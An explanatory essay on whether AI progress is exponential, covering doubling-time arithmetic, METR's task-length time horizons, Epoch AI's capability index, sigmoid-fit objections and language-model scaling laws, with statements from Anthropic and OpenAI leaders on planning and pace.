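# Exponential AI progress as a basis for planning and deployment

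## What is said to grow exponentially, and what is built on it

Something grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Savings at compound interest grow this way, as does a colony of bacteria while it has enough food. People who build artificial intelligence have started calling their field's progress "the exponential", and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable models, plan years ahead expecting this progress to continue.

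The formula is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/D)

where x₀ is the quantity at the start, t is the time since then, and D is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. Suppose an AI system can today complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. A year holds three doublings, so the system will manage eight-hour tasks in one year, 64-hour tasks in two and 512-hour tasks in three, which is about three months of full-time work. Now set D at seven months instead. The figure for the third year falls to about 35 hours, less than a working week. Both curves are exponential. Most of what a planner wants to know lies in D, and the word "exponential" does not supply it.

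People often quote growth as a yearly factor g rather than a doubling time. The doubling time in months is D = 12 · ln 2 / ln g, so tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, and threefold growth means doubling every 7.6 months.

### Several quantities under one name

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A developer that runs three times as many operations as before, with a method that needs half as many for the same result, has six times the effective compute. If both factors grow exponentially, their product also grows exponentially, and faster than either. If, to use illustrative figures, operations double every six months and algorithmic efficiency doubles every twelve, effective compute grows eightfold a year, doubling every four months.

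Those are inputs. The best-known output measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can do tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, however long the model itself takes. The evaluation organisation METR estimates time horizons from tests, mostly on software tasks. The one hour in the example above was a time horizon.

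Revenue is another, separate exponential. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the company's revenue had grown from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to $9–10 billion in 2025. That is roughly tenfold a year. He put the growth in the computing capacity that the whole industry builds at about threefold a year, so it takes more than twice as long to double. He also said that revenue cannot keep growing at this rate forever, because the economy is only so large, and guessed that growth would slow somewhat during 2026. He described the capability of the models as one fast exponential and diffusion, the spread of the technology into use across firms and households, as a second that follows from it.

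Prices also fall exponentially, though estimates of the rate vary widely. In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI drops about tenfold every twelve months. Nine months later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) gave 40-fold a year as a reasonable estimate. Over two years, the first rate makes a given capability 100 times cheaper and the second makes it 1,600 times cheaper. Altman's own example, a 150-fold fall in price between the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o, works out to nearly 30-fold a year even if it took eighteen months.

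Index scores behave differently from all of these. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that is higher for models that do well on harder tests. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by convention, with 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 for GPT-5, released fourteen months later in August 2025. Since April 2024 the best score has risen linearly, by about 15 points a year. It would be meaningless to say that the ECI "doubled", because the scale has no true zero. Adding 100 to every score would change the ratios between scores but not the differences. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, built mostly on private benchmarks. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable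 with the public ones.

### How a straight line can be an exponential

Take the logarithm of both sides of the growth formula and it becomes

log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/D

which is a straight line with slope 1/D. This is why charts of training compute or time horizons usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Steady exponential growth looks straight there, and a bend shows that the doubling time has changed.

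The ECI offers a less obvious case. Epoch AI fits a logistic curve, the usual formula for an S-curve, to turn a model's index value C into the score s it should get on a particular benchmark. In its standard form the curve is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

with d for the benchmark's difficulty and a for the steepness of the curve. Rearranged, the odds of success, s/(1 − s), equal e^(a(C − d)). So if C rises by the same number of points every year, the odds rise by the same *factor* every year. Take an invented benchmark with a steepness of 0.1 per point, and a model that scores 50% on it. Fifteen ECI points later the score is 82%, and after another fifteen it is 95%. The odds have gone from 1 to 4.5 to 20. The same two years of progress are a straight line in the index, an exponential in the odds, and in percentage points a curve that is visibly flattening out.

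It is unclear which of these measures shows the real shape of progress. Epoch AI treats the ECI's scale as linear, so in theory a ten-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that any such scale exists. Modelling assumptions fix the spacing of the ECI, much as they do for IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Epoch AI concedes part of this in its discussion of the index, saying that a time horizon has a concrete interpretation but covers a narrow set of tasks, while the ECI is broader but abstract, and no ECI value yet corresponds to human-level ability.

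The objection seems right about capability in general. It matters less for planning, because the date on which a system first does a given week-long job reliably is the same whatever scale is used to plot it. Dollars, operations and hours are also well-defined units. The mistake is to treat growth in one quantity as growth in another, as when someone points to tenfold revenue growth and concludes that the models are getting ten times better each year.

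Developers describe this growth inconsistently. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that formula, intelligence rises linearly when resources grow exponentially. Sixteen months later Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". (A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its compute, size or data.) The two statements conflict if both are read as functions of computing power, because a logarithm flattens as its input grows while an exponential steepens. Amodei was closer to Altman's version in his remarks to Patel, where he described results on mathematics contests as log-linear in the length of training and spoke of "log returns to scale". The charitable reading of Amodei's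 essay is that capability, measured in some unit such as hours of human work, grows exponentially over *time* while developers keep multiplying the compute.

### Has been, will be, ought to be

The idea of exponential progress combines three claims. The historical claim is that progress has been exponential so far, which can be tested by measurement. The predictive claim is that the growth will continue. Past data alone cannot settle this, because an S-curve looks exponential in its early part. One also needs reasons to think that whatever drove the growth (money, chips, electricity, ideas) will keep coming and keep producing progress. The normative claim is that the growth should be sustained, which depends on its benefits and dangers and on whether anyone can manage the dangers at that speed.

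A person can accept the history and the forecast but reject the norm, as Amodei now does. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) held that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer and that developers must therefore slow down. In *Three Observations*, Altman leans toward accepting the norm. He argued that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future. This is worded as a forecast, but Altman raises and spends the investment in question, and elsewhere in the essay he suggests that relentlessly driving down the cost of intelligence may be a good way to spread its benefits. His prediction is therefore hard to separate from his recommendation. It is also partly self-fulfilling, since compute grows because companies that expect growth buy more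 of it.

A planner who uses the predictive claim as a premise acts today on the value the formula gives for a later date. The risk depends on the lead time L, the time between making a decision and benefiting from it. If the planner assumes a doubling time D and the true one is D′, the forecast is off by a factor of 2^(L/D − L/D′). With four months assumed and seven months true, a two-year forecast overshoots about sixfold, while a six-month forecast overshoots by a factor of 1.6, which most businesses could absorb.

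### The premise in the developers' words

Amodei told Patel in the February interview that "we are near the end of the exponential", a phrase also used in its title. He meant that AI was nearing the top of a range of ability, not that progress was about to slow. The range runs from the level of a smart high-school student through that of a college student to doctoral and professional work, and ends with what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", a large number of AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners. Later in the interview he said that "the exponential of the underlying technology will continue as it has before", even past that point, though further gains might become less valuable once the models had solved, for example, human biology.

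He was 90% confident that the "country of geniuses" would exist within ten years, and had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three. His remaining doubt came from possible events such as an invasion of Taiwan, where many of the most advanced chips are made, and from tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Patel pointed out that someone else could look at the same progress since 2012 and expect a human-like agent by 2035. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by pursuing goals and receiving rewards, but Patel noted that no public scaling law exists for it. Two people who agree on the doubling time can also disagree by years about the date, because they have to judge for themselves where on the curve expert level lies.

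By June the premise had become an explicit conditional. Amodei wrote that if "these scaling laws continue for only a year or two longer", powerful AI is the likely result, and he based proposals for government on that. He justified mandatory third-party testing of the largest models mainly by risks that he considered already present, above all in cybersecurity, so the case for testing mostly survives if the growth stalls. His advice to drug regulators depends more on continued growth. He said they should write standards now for accepting AI simulation in place of some slow experiments, because a flood of new drug candidates is coming if his predictions are correct. Without that growth, there is much less urgency to change drug approval.

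OpenAI's version extends a series of time horizons and does not use the word "exponential". According to OpenAI, AI went in a few years from doing software tasks that take a person a few seconds to doing tasks that take more than an hour, and the company expected systems that handle days or weeks of work "soon". It was "pretty confident" that AI would make significant scientific discoveries in 2028 and beyond, but added that it could be wrong. Two hedges set the document apart from Amodei's statements of the same period. OpenAI expected daily life to feel surprisingly constant despite these advances, because people's habits have a lot of inertia. It also described two possible worlds, one in which AI spreads like earlier technologies and ordinary policy tools suffice, and one in which superintelligence arrives at a speed that society has never seen, with different policies for each.

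### What depends on it

Decisions that assume exponential progress depend on different curves. How much computing capacity to buy depends most on revenue. A data centre takes a year or two to build, and Amodei reckons that a developer that bought enough capacity for the full trend could go bankrupt if it misjudged the growth of demand by a single year. Product decisions depend on time horizons and prices. A company has to choose whether to design for the current model or the one it expects by launch, and Amodei told Patel that any given product probably makes sense only for a certain range of model capability. Release decisions (who gets a new model, after which tests, with which safeguards) depend on when particular dangerous abilities appear, which a smooth average may predict badly.

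The decision about pace differs from the others because it changes the curve instead of responding to it. In late November 2026, Anthropic made decisions about both deployment and pace. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January.

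## What benchmark trends show

The best-known evidence that AI progress has been exponential so far is METR's chart of time horizons, which plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method, which reduces thousands of pass-or-fail results to a single doubling time. Each step involves a choice that can change the estimate.

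### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR first put together 170 tasks. Sixty-six take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, mostly from a collection called HCAST, take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench take eight hours each. A typical nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to speed up, thirtyfold, a program that tests trading strategies. Software scores every result.

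METR then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. Their 800 or so attempts took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average taken on a logarithmic scale so that one very slow attempt does not dominate. Failed attempts do not count, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no human times.

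These people started each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. When METR tried the method on some of its internal software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A one-hour horizon therefore means an hour of a capable newcomer's time, which may be a few minutes for someone who knows the project.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its record of successes and failures:

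p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the length of the task. The fit estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

h₈₀ = h · e^(−ln 4/β)

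Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1. If β is about the same for old and new models, the two horizons must double at nearly the same rate, and they did, every 204 days at 80% and every 207 days at 50%.

A model can succeed consistently on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

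The last step is a linear regression of log h on release date. The slope gives the doubling time, originally estimated at 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The line ran from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds in 2019, to OpenAI's o3, with 110 minutes in April 2025. The method does not force these points onto a straight line. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, it estimates each model's horizon without using release dates. They criticise much else about the chart but accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding.

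### The series and its ceiling

METR revised the test in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The next leading model came out about a week later, and Cotra (2026), who works at METR, discussed its result in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
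|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The last interval spans a factor of twelve. Cotra explained that Opus 4.6 had nearly saturated the test, solving almost every task, and that METR had guessed at human times for many of the longest tasks. With so few failures, it is hard to estimate the task length at which the success rate drops to one half. In its progress report for February 2026, METR also described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

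On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's replacement evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. These include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reported that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker where a task calls for judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend is thus best supported for work that software can check, and the chart does not measure everything that a researcher does.

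The estimated growth rate depends on the year the trend line starts. On a combination of the old and new tests, the doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. These differences are large in terms of annual growth. Doubling every 207 days means growth of 3.4 times a year, while doubling every 131 days means about 7 times and every 89 days about 17 times. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, split the data by calendar year and put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August.

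The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Switching from METR's old test to its new one shortened it by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023 and from 109 to 89 for the trend since 2024. The trend became steeper, according to METR, because estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. Two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 gained 55% and Opus 4.5 gained 11%. METR gave an interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023 but none for the 89-day figure, which rests on less than two years of releases. Planners who need a single number should probably use 131 days and treat 89 as the fast case.

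### What errors in the human times can do

METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian find that 29% of task lengths come from an expert's estimate instead of a valid set of human times. Errors in these lengths need not change the doubling time. If every recorded time is too long by the same factor c, every log t is too high by log c, and so is every log h. The line on the chart moves up but keeps the same slope, so the doubling time doesn't change.

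*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, supports this. It treated the human times as uncertain and carried that uncertainty through to the final figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less secure. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The reanalysis is a pseudonymous blog post, not a refereed study, but in their original paper Kwa and colleagues also expressed more confidence in the slope than in any one model's horizon.

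Errors in the human task times would change the trend's slope only if they grew or shrank with task length. Kwa and colleagues found a likely case when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from public software projects. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, against 143 days on METR's own tasks for 2024 models. Annotators had estimated how long each bug would take an engineer who already knew the code, and these estimates may fall further short of a newcomer's time for easy bugs than for hard ones. ErnestScribbler notes that stronger engineers may have taken the harder METR tasks, a bias that METR's public data cannot rule out. An average engineer would then need longer for those tasks than METR recorded, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

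Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They instead fitted a flexible curve to 26 models and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a two-minute one, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, even though both are tenfold gains. Their version also predicts results on held-out tasks better than METR's does. The finding is an example of the uneven scales criticized in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, which applies the same criticism to people who claim that AI is "hitting the wall".

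The flat stretch casts some doubt on the recent acceleration. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, so any trend that begins in 2023 or 2024 includes a stretch that models could cross with little real improvement. One rough check is to use only models beyond that stretch. The horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to twelve hours for Opus 4.6, which is 3.6 doublings in 346 days, or one every 97 days. Using the ends of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 gives a range of 57 to 144 days. Two points are too few for a reliable trend, and METR corrected an error in its calculations between the two estimates. Still, the whole range is below seven months, so the flat stretch does not seem to account for the faster pace.

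### Extending the line to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues extended their own line to 167 hours, about the working time in a month, and reached it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The same calculation can now start from Opus 4.6, at 12 hours in February 2026. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167/12) = 3.8

and multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait. If 80% horizons are still about five times shorter, as they were in 2025, reaching a month at 80% takes another log₂ 5 = 2.3 doublings.

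| Doubling time | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | August 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 207 days | April 2028 | July 2029 |

The difference in doubling time alone separates the dates at 50% success by fifteen months, and uncertainty in the starting point adds about as much again. With a doubling time of 131 days, starting at the bottom of the Opus 4.6 interval gives November 2027, and starting at the top gives July 2026, which has already passed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economic study of coding agents, makes similar projections for time horizons of a working day, week, month and year, and resamples the models 10,000 times to put a band around each date. It excludes models with time horizons above 16 hours, and its bands cover variation among the chosen models but not uncertainty in METR's tasks,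 which is one of the main sources of error.

Under the three doubling times, the best model would have had a time horizon of about 113, 55 or 31 hours by 20 November 2026, the day of METR's new evaluations. All three figures are above the older test's 16-hour limit, so it could not have been used to distinguish between them. Deciding between the forecasts of a month-long horizon next January and in 2028 therefore depends on tasks that METR has only just begun to use.

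Even a correct date would apply only to self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR warns that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on research tasks inside AI companies are far shorter than the chart implies. The trend may be similar for messy tasks, but at a lower level. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on the messier half but improved at a similar rate on both halves.

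### Whether progress has sped up

Growth estimates for the ECI, Epoch AI's combined index, vary less than those for the time horizon, partly because the index averages over many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024, close to its earlier figure of 15. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). After three years, growth at 14 and 16.4 points a year would differ by about seven points, or half a year of progress. Over the same period, time horizons that doubled every 89 and 207 days would end up differing by a factor of about 130.

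The periods differ, so the gap between 14 and 16.4 could reflect a recent acceleration or a difference in the benchmarks, or it could mean little. A larger change may have happened at Anthropic, where METR found development going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

The most careful test of acceleration in the public data is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It used four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and two indices that Epoch AI built for the test. One index combines several mathematics benchmarks. The other is based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools.

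To each measure Epoch AI fitted eight curves:

- a single straight line
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line with at most one bend
- five curves that steepen over time: a straight line with a slowly growing slope, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola

Reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. The names of the curves can mislead because the horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The straight line represents exponential growth in hours, the exponential curve represents growth whose rate itself grows exponentially, and the hyperbola reaches infinity on a definite date.

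A flexible enough curve will fit any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of models released in the following six months, and recorded the error. It then repeated these steps, adding one model at a time, until it reached the end of the data. The curve with the lowest average error ranked first. Epoch AI repeated the exercise with four ways of preparing the data and checked whether dropping a single model or a short period would change the ranking.

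The pair of straight lines gave the best predictions for the ECI, the METR horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. This fits METR's figures well, since 89 days is a bit less than half of 196. However, several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. If there was one switch to a faster exponential, planners can use the new doubling time for the next few years, but if the rate is still rising, every forecast made with a constant doubling time will be too low.

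The two-line model also succeeds partly because of hindsight. Nobody fitting curves in mid-2024 would have known that a second line should start a few months later, and forecasters today do not know when to start a third.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for its tight limit on attempts and tools, but adds that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The other three measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics, which are ideal for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answer, and developers have deliberately worked on them. It is quite possible that the pace of progress doubled in those subjects and hardly changed elsewhere.

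Epoch AI did not include an S-curve among its eight curves. The pair of lines and the line with one bend can show a slowdown, because the later part may be flatter than the earlier part, but none of the eight flattens gradually towards a ceiling. Epoch AI asked whether progress had sped up, not whether it was about to level off.

### The S-curve objection

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a levelling-off just as well. They took the 15 leading models in the original series, up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, or logistic curve:

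h(d) = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours per month is fastest, came out at 6 June 2025. If so, progress had already begun to slow in absolute terms eight months before the paper appeared. METR had claimed that such a fit puts the inflection far in the future.

They also proposed a reason for a plateau. In their second model a horizon is the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning:

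h(d) = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The base term b and the reasoning term r are both sigmoids, and r applies only to reasoning models. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the base technology and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, larger models and more data drove growth until they became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the curve rising. Without another advance, growth ends when reasoning also levels off.

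A theorem in the paper shows how such a relay can resemble exponential growth. It multiplies k sigmoids whose inflection points are a distance α apart, with α at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Well before its inflection, each sigmoid grows like e^x, so the product grows like e^(kx). Each sigmoid then flattens in turn, and after the last inflection the product is stuck between one quarter and one. What happens in between is easier to see from the growth rate of f, the slope of its logarithm, which works out as

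(1 − σ(x − α)) + (1 − σ(x − 2α)) + … + (1 − σ(x − kα))

Each bracket is close to 1 before its sigmoid's inflection and close to 0 after it. With three technologies, the growth rate therefore falls from about 3 to 2, then to 1, then to 0. On a logarithmic chart with a dozen noisy points, much of this growth could look like a straight line.

The expression also shows a weakness in the theorem as an account of AI. Every bracket shrinks over time, so the growth rate can only fall, but the measured growth rate of time horizons has risen since 2023. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data avoids this problem because the factor 1 + γ₂r stays at 1 until reasoning appears and then rises. In this model, the arrival of a new technology accelerates growth, much as Epoch AI found. The theorem shows that a plateau can follow a long period of near-exponential growth, but it does not fit the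 growth that has occurred.

The single-sigmoid fit also has problems. Ge and colleagues fitted and scored the curve on the same 15 models, and a sigmoid has three adjustable parameters, while an exponential has two. They also minimised the squared error in the horizon itself instead of its logarithm, which gives the early models almost no weight. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. A curve that assigned it a minute would be wrong by a factor of thirty but would add less than 1 to the total squared error, measured in minutes. Missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by ten would add 100. The fit therefore depends mostly on the last year or so of data and very little on the six years over which the growth looked exponential. The sigmoid's mean squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but this means little because the error is measured in the horizon itself and METR fitted its curve to logarithms.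 Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that all their fits are in-sample.

Later models provide a better test of the single sigmoid, and it has failed as a forecast. A sigmoid is at exactly half its ceiling at its inflection. On the test that Ge and colleagues used, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July, so the curve must have passed through roughly 100 minutes at its June inflection. That puts the ceiling at around 200 minutes, a little over three hours. Opus 4.5, released soon after the last model in their data, scored 289 minutes on the same test, though with a very wide interval. Opus 4.6 then scored 12 hours on the newer test. GPT-5 scored 55% higher on that test than on the older one, but even a ceiling raised by 55% would be just over five hours, slightly below the bottom of the Opus 4.6 interval.

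The two-technology model has lasted longer because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, but both projections were too low. With a doubling time of seven months, the 173-minute time horizon of GPT-5.1 Codex Max would grow to under four hours by February 2026 and about six hours by July. Opus 4.6 had already reached twelve hours in February.

The model also implies that the horizon can grow less than fourfold after June 2026, from roughly six hours to less than a day, because each of its two sigmoids can at most double after its inflection. Reliable measurements on longer tasks could rule out this limit, and the continued exponential growth reported in November counts against it. A defender could still refit the model with a later inflection point so that it fits all the data again.

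### Why early data cannot settle it

That kind of rescue is always available, for a reason that lies in the mathematics of the S-curve. A logistic curve with ceiling K follows the equation

dh/dt = r · h · (1 − h/K)

Dividing by h gives the growth rate, r(1 − h/K). While h is tiny compared with the ceiling K, this rate is close to r and the curve is nearly exponential. When h reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by a tenth, to 0.9r, and the doubling time has lengthened by a ninth, for example from 131 days to 146. METR's interval for the trend since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so a slowdown of this size would be undetectable.

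If growth is logistic, a company that bought computers based on an exponential forecast would notice nothing unusual at first, but the gap between the two curves does not stay small for long. On a logistic curve, the ratio h/(K − h) grows exponentially at the rate r. The ratio is 1/9 when h is a tenth of the ceiling K and 1 when h is half of it, so going from a tenth to half takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 of the original doubling times, or about 14 months at 131 days each. In that time h rises fivefold, while an exponential at the original rate would rise ninefold. After another 14 months, the logistic curve is at nine times its starting value and the exponential is at 81 times.

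Suppose the ceiling for 50% horizons were 120 hours. Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, would have reached a tenth of it. The chart up to February 2026 would have looked almost exactly as exponential as it would with no ceiling, but models would never reach the month-long horizon extrapolated above.

One can also run the calculation backwards and try to estimate the ceiling from the slowdown. If the current growth rate is a fraction ρ of the original one, then

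K = h/(1 − ρ)

If ρ is 0.9, the ceiling is ten times the current horizon. If ρ is 0.8, the ceiling is five times the current horizon, and if ρ is 1, there is no ceiling. An error of ten percentage points in either direction, which is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's growth rates, therefore allows anything from a plateau within a year or two to unlimited growth. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting logistic curves, which is that with only the left side of the curve to work from, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. METR is also correct that there has been no sign of slowing, but we would not expect to see one until the horizon is a good part of the way to the ceiling, whether or not there is a ceiling.

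The formula also assumes that r is constant, but reasoning models suggest that it is not. A new method can raise the growth rate or lift the ceiling before growth on the old curve has visibly slowed. Ge and colleagues conclude that forecasting AI depends on whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning will follow, and that answering this requires knowledge of the field. METR's chart does not show the money, chips and training methods behind each point, and a ceiling would have to come from one of these.

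## What scaling laws and resource limits imply

Developers expect more computing power to give better models because of scaling laws. The basic formula is

L = L∞ + a · C^(−α)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and C is the training compute. L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because part of any text is unpredictable. The constants a and α come from fitting the curve to a series of trained models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, presents the formula as a fit that holds over a large but finite range, with slopes that differ between experiments.

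Halving the term a · C^(−α) takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which made these laws famous, predicted an α of 0.054, and people usually round it to 0.05. With α = 0.05, the factor is 2^20, or about a million.

That million is often misread. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve with no floor, so it applies to the whole loss. According to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly every study that leaves out the floor gets an exponent of about 0.05. An exponent fitted with a floor describes only the reducible loss, the part above the floor, and it can be much larger. The best-known law of this kind, named after the model Chinchilla, treats the size of the model, N, and the amount of training text, D, separately:

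L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest loss the law allows. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives exponents of around 0.3 for this law. Compute, C, is proportional to N times D, so if both exponents are 0.3, the best use of extra compute is to increase both N and D with the square root of C. The reducible loss, which is the part above E, then falls as C^(−0.15), and halving it takes about 100 times more compute.

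The two exponents can describe the same curve. The exponent for the whole loss equals the exponent for the reducible part multiplied by the share of the loss that is reducible. If a third of the loss is reducible, an exponent of 0.15 for the reducible part becomes 0.05 for the whole loss. The reducible share shrinks as models improve, so the whole loss falls more and more slowly. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that with enough compute, only the irreducible loss is left and every sensible way of training works about equally well.

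Nobody knows exactly where the floor on loss is. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) tried to reproduce one of the original Chinchilla fits and found that it did not match the data and that its confidence intervals were far too narrow. Intervals that tight would have needed over 600,000 experiments, and the Chinchilla team had probably run fewer than 500. Still, these curves can extrapolate well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

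### Steady gains from growing inputs

If training compute grows by a factor of g every year, the reducible loss shrinks by a factor of g^α every year, which is exponential decay. If compute quadruples each year and α is 0.15, the reducible loss falls by 19% a year and halves every 3.3 years. Progress looks steady because the developer uses four times as much compute for each year's improvement as for the previous year's.

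If the developer instead adds the same *amount* of compute every year, compute doubles in the first year but grows only from ten units to eleven in the tenth. The reducible loss falls by 10% in the first year and by 1.4% in the tenth. The scaling law is the same in both cases, so the steady improvement in the earlier case comes from multiplying compute every year.

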